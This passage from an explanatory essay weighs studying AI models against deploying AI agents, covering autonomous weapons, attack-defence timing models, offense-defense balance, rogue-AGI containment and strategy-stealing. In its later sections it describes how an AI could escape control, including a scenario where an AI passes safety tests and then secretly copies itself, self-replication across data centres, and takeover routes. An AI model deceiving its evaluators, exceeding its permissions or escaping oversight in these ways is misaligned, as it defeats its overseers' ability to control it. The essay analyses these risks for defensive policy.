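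Hudson wants a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after any strike that does grave harm to civilians. As with a trading halt, nobody would have to establish the cause before stopping. But exchanges stop buyers and sellers together, whereas an army that pauses during a war gives its enemy time to recover.

### Does delay make war less likely?

Paul Scharre, a former American soldier who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, makes this contrast central to his book *Army of None* (2018). He warns of a "flash war", in which two countries' automatic systems react to each other faster than anyone can intervene. Suppose one side's patrol drone turns sharply to avoid a collision, and the other side's drone treats the turn as an attack and fires. A ship's defences fire back, and dozens of people die before either government learns what happened. Each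 system may have followed its rules correctly, like the selling program in 2010. Stock exchanges can halt trading and cancel absurd trades the same evening, but Scharre points out that nobody has the authority to pause a war, and a missile strike can't be undone.

Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer made a similar argument in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). No country can test its systems against an enemy's secret ones, so the first full trial of how they interact would be a real crisis. The economist Thomas Schelling had already argued in the 1960s that a crisis is most dangerous when both sides see a large advantage in striking first. Each then has to worry that the other will attack, either because it wants war or because it fears being attacked first. If both know that they can safely wait a day, neither has much reason to attack on a doubtful warning.

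On this view, slowness can be an advantage of microscope AI. A government that used it would enter a crisis with better general knowledge, perhaps about how rivals tend to misread military exercises, and its leaders would make the decisions at human speed. They would get no advice from the model about the crisis itself, but they also wouldn't be under pressure from its recommendations to act within minutes.

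The reply is that a side that waits may lose to one that doesn't. Robert Work, US deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, asked what the country should do if its competitors' machines made faster decisions, even bad ones. The problem is serious in missile defence. If 20 missiles are 40 seconds from a warship, and an officer needs 5 seconds to approve each shot, the ship can fire at only eight of them. Scharre notes that at least 30 countries therefore already have defences that can fire by themselves while people supervise. Such systems make terrible mistakes, as in 2003, when American Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. But designers can limit what the systems fire at and for how long, and the systems don't decide whether to go to war.

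Each side of this argument is most convincing about a different kind of decision. Shooting down an incoming missile has to be fast, and engineers can prepare for it with fairly simple software. A country can often wait to decide whether to retaliate if enough of its forces will survive an attack. The hard cases lie between these, such as a battle in which hundreds of drones on each side hunt for one another and change tactics every few minutes. A commander who has to approve every move could lose the battle while reading the first report, and a fixed set of rules might soon stop working as the tactics change.

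An agreement could remove some of this pressure by slowing both sides at once. In November 2026, the 128 countries that belong to a UN convention on conventional weapons decided to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that they couldn't agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing the Guardian, reports that more than 100 countries wanted a new law but Russia objected, and the convention requires every member to agree. The resulting rules may not be binding.

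Binding rules would also be hard to enforce. A drone that needs a person's permission to fire can look the same as one that doesn't, and its owner may be able to remove that requirement with a software update. A country that suspected its rival of planning this would want to be ready to do the same. Narrower promises have been easier to make. In November 2024, the presidents of the United States and China agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both countries have missile submarines, so neither loses much by waiting for a person to decide, whereas a drone that waits for permission may be destroyed before it gets an answer.

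## Rival AI systems: can a defender that only studies its models hold out?

Critics of microscope AI worry less about drones, which are fairly simple opponents, than about a general AI agent that makes its own plans, whether it works for a rival government or has escaped everyone's control. If only another powerful agent can counter it, a country that just studies its models is seriously vulnerable.

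"Countering" a rival AI can mean several things, however. A defender may want to resist its attacks, to match what its owner gains from it, or to stop it altogether, by preventing anyone from building it or by shutting it down. These aims leave people very different amounts of time:

| Aim | What must happen fast | What people can do over months or years |
|---|---|---|
| Resist its attacks | Detect an attack and cut off whatever it has reached | Repair software, separate networks, stockpile vaccines |
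| Match its owner's gains | Very little on any one day, though small gaps add up | Do research, build factories, form alliances |
| Prevent it or shut it down | Disconnect it before it copies itself widely | Keep track of AI chips, agree on limits, install off-switches |

A country can succeed at one of these and fail at another. It might protect its power stations so well that no AI can disrupt them but still fall far behind a rival whose agents design better chips and medicines.

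### A race between attack and defence

In their draft paper *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether the future will contain one dominant superintelligent AI or several. They consider attacks between power-seeking systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can plan and act across many fields. The first AGI has a reason to disable any other that might later get in its way, and the second has a reason to protect itself.

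Their calculation uses three lengths of time. Attack time, *AT*, is how long the first AGI takes to plan and carry out an attack. Defence time, *DT*, is how long the second AGI takes to plan and set up a defence. Lag time, *LT*, is how far the second is behind the first. Each AGI also needs a takeoff time, *TT*, to become capable of attacking or defending.

Counting from the moment the first AGI begins its takeoff, its attack comes after *TT* + *AT*. The second AGI's defence is ready after *LT* + *TT* + *DT*. Since *TT* appears on both sides, it cancels out, and the attack succeeds when:

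*AT* < *LT* + *DT*

A defender that works as fast as the attacker therefore loses, because it started later. In one of their examples, *AT* is 100, *DT* is 50 and *LT* is 51, so the defence is ready at 101, just after the attack. Slowing both sides down can save the defender. If both had fewer resources and took 50 percent longer over everything except the lag, the attack would come at 150 and the defence would be ready at 126.

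Nobody knows the real values, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein work with probabilities. In their sample figures, someone who expects a lag of months but attack and defence times of days would give the attacker at least a 92 percent chance of success. With an average lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and a defence time of 3, the chance is about 0.3 percent.

### Adding the comprehension delay

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein don't discuss microscope AI, but we can extend their calculation to a defender that has to study a model before it can plan its defence. The comprehension delay, *E* + *U*, joins the defender's side, and the attack succeeds when:

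*AT* < *LT* + *E* + *U* + *DT*

Take the case that is so favourable to the defender, and measure the times in days. The defence is ready on day 18 and the attack comes on day 30, so the defender has 12 days to spare. With the same uncertainty about each time as in the original example, the attacker's chances rise quickly as the study gets longer:

| Comprehension delay | Chance that the attack succeeds |
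|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| 7 days | 13% |
| 12 days | 50% |
| 17 days | 87% |
| 20 days | 97% |

Less than three weeks of study is enough to take a defender from almost certain survival to almost certain defeat. Faster interpretability tools might not save it, because the defence time of 3 days assumes that an AGI does the work. If people need 60 days to build the same defence, they will finish on day 75 even if they understand everything immediately.

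The defenders can be ready in time if they start early enough. As with the water company's valves, they have to finish studying and building before the event, but here they can also use the time the attacker needs to prepare. If study takes 180 days, building the defence takes 60 and preparing the attack takes 30, they need to start at least 210 days before the rival begins preparing.

Whether the defenders can start that early depends on what they need to learn. They may be able to learn about the common weaknesses of power grids from an older model. But if the attack relies on a discovery that only the rival's newest AI has made, they may have to wait until they have trained an equally capable model, and then the lag matters again.

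### What the timing model leaves out

The simplest version of the timing model makes defence look harder than it need be, because the defender does nothing until its own AGI is ready. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein themselves recommend a "defense head start", in which engineers find and repair weaknesses in their systems beforehand. In another respect, the model makes defence look too easy. It has only one round, and a finished defence stops every later attack, whereas a real opponent would look for a way around it.

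They also warn against using the model for conflicts between AGIs and people. People have no takeoff time, and there is no natural measure of how far they lag. Overpowering humanity would also resemble a conventional war more than the cyberattacks they based the model on. A country that only studies its AI models is a human defender, so the table above uses the model beyond its purpose. The percentages are much less certain than the conclusion that a delay hurts the defender.

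The simplest version also assumes that the first AGI attacks as soon as it can. In a later version it first weighs the likely results. Let *V* be the value it places on victory, *F* the value of a failed attack and *Q* the value of leaving the other side alone. It attacks only if its chance of success is greater than:

(*Q* − *F*) / (*V* − *F*)

If victory is worth 100, peace 60 and failure 0, the AGI attacks when its chance of victory is above 60 percent. If retaliation lowers the value of failure to −200, the AGI needs a chance above 87 percent. A country can spend many years preparing to retaliate, and can do so without AI. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also expect fewer attacks if there are many AGIs and none can be sure that it is ahead.

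Nuclear weapons are the obvious means of retaliation, but Sam Winter-Levy says in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that nuclear deterrence doesn't end coercion, intense competition between states, or even the risk of war. The interview also raises the possibility that fast AI progress could open "windows of vulnerability" before states have time to adapt. An AI that has escaped from its owner has no cities to lose, so a threat of retaliation may not work against it at all.

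### Where attackers have the advantage

Whether attacking takes less time than defending depends partly on how much both sides invest. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) studied simple models of invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws. In both, as the two sides invest more, the increase helps the attacker at first, then the defender once investment is high enough.

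Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find the same share of them at random. If each finds one, they have almost certainly found different ones, so the attacker has one way in. If each finds 50, the defender has missed about 25 of the flaws the attacker found. If each finds 99, the defender has missed only about one. Defenders therefore gain a great deal from a very thorough search.

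But defenders have to search as thoroughly as the attacker. If the attacker's agents find 99 flaws and a defender with a list of patterns from a microscope finds 10, the attacker can still use about 89. A defender probably does need to run a strong model for this job. It doesn't need an agent that acts on its own, because people can use a tool to search their own software months before an attack and decide what to do with the results.

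Experts disagree about whether AI will favour cyber attackers or defenders. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the American security think tank CNAS, finds that AI has traditionally helped defenders but may come to favour attackers. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do.

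Otto and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, look beyond computer networks. They ask whether AI that does what its owners intend could protect the world from hostile AI capable of taking over. They call their ratings speculative:

| Domain | Who has the advantage now | Examples of defences |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Attackers, strongly | Faster detection of new diseases, screening of DNA orders |
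| Computer networks | Attackers, moderately | Proofs that software is correct, automatic repair |
| Propaganda aimed at the public | Unclear, perhaps attackers | Tools for checking claims |
| Manipulation of individuals | Unclear | AI advisers that detect manipulation |
| Physical attacks | Depends on the situation | Surveillance, stronger buildings, defences against drones |
| Control of parts of the economy | Uncertain | Trustworthy AI that takes the positions first |

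Only some of these defences need fast AI. A company that sells DNA can check orders against a list of dangerous sequences, and people can take years to improve the list. But an AI adviser that warns a minister about manipulation in a conversation has to run during that conversation.

Otto and Martin would combine many imperfect defences, so that one catches what another misses. If three independent layers each stop 80 percent of attacks, fewer than 1 in 100 get through all three. But they point out that this fails if attackers can take over by winning in a single domain. For example, even excellent network security doesn't stop an AI that attacks with an engineered disease.

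### Defenders have to obey the law

Otto and Martin's most distinctive point is that a defensive AI's owner has to obey the law. A hostile AI can break into servers, steal money, use it to hire people, and lie to them. A security company's AI may have few legal options outside its clients' computers. A police AI could do more, but only after a crime and only in its own country. A military AI could act abroad, but might start a war.

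Defenders have advantages, such as public trust, legal access to money and staff, and help from the authorities. But if an AI could take power without breaking any law, the police would have no grounds to stop it. The hostile AI's owner may also want it to succeed, and so refuse to let the defenders switch it off.

This weakens the case for using agents to defend against agents. Suppose a hospital's defensive agent works out within a second that an attack comes from a rented server abroad. If the law bars it from interfering with that server, much of its speed is useless. It can still disconnect the hospital's own computers, but so can an ordinary quarantine program. The law removes part of the benefit of a powerful agent, while leaving most slow preparation unaffected. Governments could relax these laws, though Otto and Martin note that the new rules might be dangerous or hard to pass.

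### Why good AI might not be enough

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, doubts that good AGIs would reliably stop bad ones. In *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, he notes that for a while nobody may have a good AGI, because nobody has yet learned how to control one. Even after that, an out-of-control AGI could steal, spread disinformation, and cause wars, blackouts or pandemics. It also wouldn't have to get people with different beliefs and goals to agree on a plan.

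Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, adds the problem of trust. A government's AGI might report that a rogue system is hiding in the banking network and that the only safe course is to switch the network off for a week. Each hour of discussion helps the rogue system if the AGI is right, but obeying the AGI could wreck the economy if it is mistaken or dishonest. Officials would probably want to check the report first, so even a very fast AGI would have to wait for much slower humans.

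Byrnes doesn't expect better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society to solve these problems. The remedies that might work are extreme, and he thinks they are unlikely to happen. Governments could forcibly prevent anyone from building AGI, or hand the defence to friendly AGIs that people can no longer correct. The second option would be about as far from microscope AI as possible.

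If Byrnes is right, deploying agents doesn't fix the weakness critics see in microscope AI. Defenders may lose to an out-of-control AGI whether they deploy agents or only study their models, so the existence of such threats isn't enough to show that people should deploy agents. The decision should depend on how much agents improve the defenders' chances and how much danger the agents add.

Suppose a defender that only studies its models has a 10 percent chance of surviving a hostile AGI. Using its own agents would raise this to 40 percent, but with a 10 percent chance that they cause a disaster themselves. Its overall chance would then be 36 percent (0.4 × 0.9), so it should use them. If agents raised the chance only to 15 percent and were 40 percent likely to cause a disaster, the overall chance would be 9 percent, slightly worse than without them. These numbers are made up, and Byrnes's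 argument doesn't include real ones, but it makes the second case more plausible than it looks to someone who assumes that good agents would win.

### Preventing a rogue AI or shutting it down

Because defence may fail, Byrnes strongly emphasizes preventing dangerous AGIs from existing. Prevention is mostly slow work done by people. Otto and Martin say that governments can already stop an AI project fairly easily before deployment, without using AI, if they have political support, but that this support doesn't exist, mainly because too few people know about the problem.

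*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes enforcing limits on AI by controlling advanced chips. Since only a few companies make these chips, states and an international body could monitor where they go and how people use them. If someone used them to build a forbidden system, states could respond with measures that include collective off-switches. People could spend years designing and negotiating all this, and none of it would require a country to deploy its own most powerful model.

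Enforcing a ban on rival AI systems might require someone to deploy a powerful AI at least once. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that AGIs able to improve themselves would keep spreading even if developers learned how to make them obey. Its author hopes that governments will declare a worldwide moratorium on building more of them and use AGI to enforce it with as little force as possible. A defender with only microscopes would have to rely on inspectors, chip controls and its allies.

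Once a hostile AI is loose, there may be very little time to shut it down. *How to kill a rogue AI*, an article in Vox, notes that current models already run in several data centres, and that a rogue AI would quickly copy itself to any others it could reach. If the number of copies doubled every ten minutes, one copy would become 64 in an hour and more than 260,000 in three hours. Large models need powerful chips, which would limit the spread, so knowing beforehand where those chips are and how to disconnect them would help greatly.

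Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines three last resorts that one country could use alone and at short notice: setting off a nuclear explosion at high altitude to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, shutting down the global internet, and using specialised tool AI. None looks like a good plan. The electromagnetic pulse would also hit hospitals and power grids. Undersea cables carry 97 percent of international internet traffic, but according to the *Vox* article there are too many cables and backup routes for anyone to shut down the whole internet by cutting them. Specialised tool AI might do less damage, but strict microscope AI would rule it out unless people wrote it as ordinary software.

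Officials would also have to know whom they were fighting. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played the senior members of the US National Security Council during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Establishing who or what was responsible was a key need, because the international response depended on it. If officials mistook a rogue AI for a Chinese operation, they might retaliate against a country whose help they needed. Investigators can set up channels to their foreign counterparts in advance, but they can't collect the evidence before the attack.

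Otto and Martin imagine a case in which people do have enough time. A company's AI passes its safety tests and then secretly copies itself. Monitoring software detects unusual traffic and computer use, other AI tools help officials interpret it, and people cut the AI off. Their success depends on the AI moving slowly to avoid attention. Otto and Martin also describe a "blitz", in which an AI attacks during or soon after its development, and the same officials might meet too late.

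### What partial protection is worth

Byrnes still sees value in defence, even if his argument could make it seem pointless. He strongly supports making humanity less vulnerable to engineered pandemics and nuclear war. He also favours limiting the power and resources of an AI that people don't fully trust, as an extra layer of protection, though he doesn't expect this to solve the hardest problems.

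Partial protection is most valuable against an AI that isn't overwhelmingly strong. Otto and Martin think an AI may attack early, even if it will probably fail, if it expects its developers to replace it within months. If such an AI has a 20 percent chance of success, defences that cut this to 10 percent halve the danger, even if they couldn't stop a superintelligence. A failed attack would also show people that the danger is real, which might create the political support for prevention that governments now lack.

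*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* cites a RAND paper that is optimistic about designing practical safeguards to protect American infrastructure from a future superintelligence. Such safeguards would work against a rogue AI, a hostile state or a company trying to seize power, while making one developer's AI safe doesn't protect against anyone else's. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience and risk management should be central to a competitive national AI strategy.

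### Matching what a rival gains

A country could survive every attack and still lose most of its influence because its rival grows faster. The best-known argument about this is the "strategy-stealing assumption", which AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano set out in 2019. Under this assumption, whatever strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain long-term influence, a group of people with similar resources could use a matching one to gain about as much influence. They could decide later what to do with it.

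The reasoning depends on symmetry. Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and people control the rest. People could then form 99 groups, each with as much as the AI. If every group can compete as well as the AI does, each should end up with about as much as the AI, and people as a whole should keep about 99 percent. In that case, a hostile AI that starts with little wouldn't win just because it is clever.

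For this to work, each group needs help from AI that is on its side and about as capable as the hostile AI. Christiano's argument is therefore reassuring if people have good agents, but discouraging for a defender that has only microscopes. Suppose the AI's 1 percent doubles in value every year, while the people's 99 percent grows by 5 percent a year. The AI overtakes them in a little over seven years without attacking anyone. If people used weaker AI and their holdings grew by 50 percent a year, they would stay ahead for about 16 years.

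Symmetry can fail even when people have equally capable AI. People need food and clean air, so an AI that needs neither can make threats that people can't return in kind. Critics have also objected that an AI which respects its users' wishes will respect their mistakes, and people can't copy a strategy that is too subtle for them to understand. Christiano answers that the AI would gather resources for its users in ways they might not have thought of, while leaving them in control, rather than follow their naive business ideas.

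A microscope defender can't give that answer, because it acts only on what people understand. Its knowledge may still be valuable. If a rival's agents find a better way to make batteries, people can study the battery and copy it, just as companies have long copied one another. They need to copy only the results that matter, without understanding how the agents found them. But a rival that makes a thousand such improvements a year will be using most of them before anyone else has worked them out.

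The remaining possibility is to slow the rival's growth. In the same example, if limits on chips kept the hostile AI's growth to 20 percent a year, it would take about 34 years to overtake people whose share grew by 5 percent. That is plenty of time for slow study, but the limits would have to last that whole time, and a short lead wouldn't be enough.
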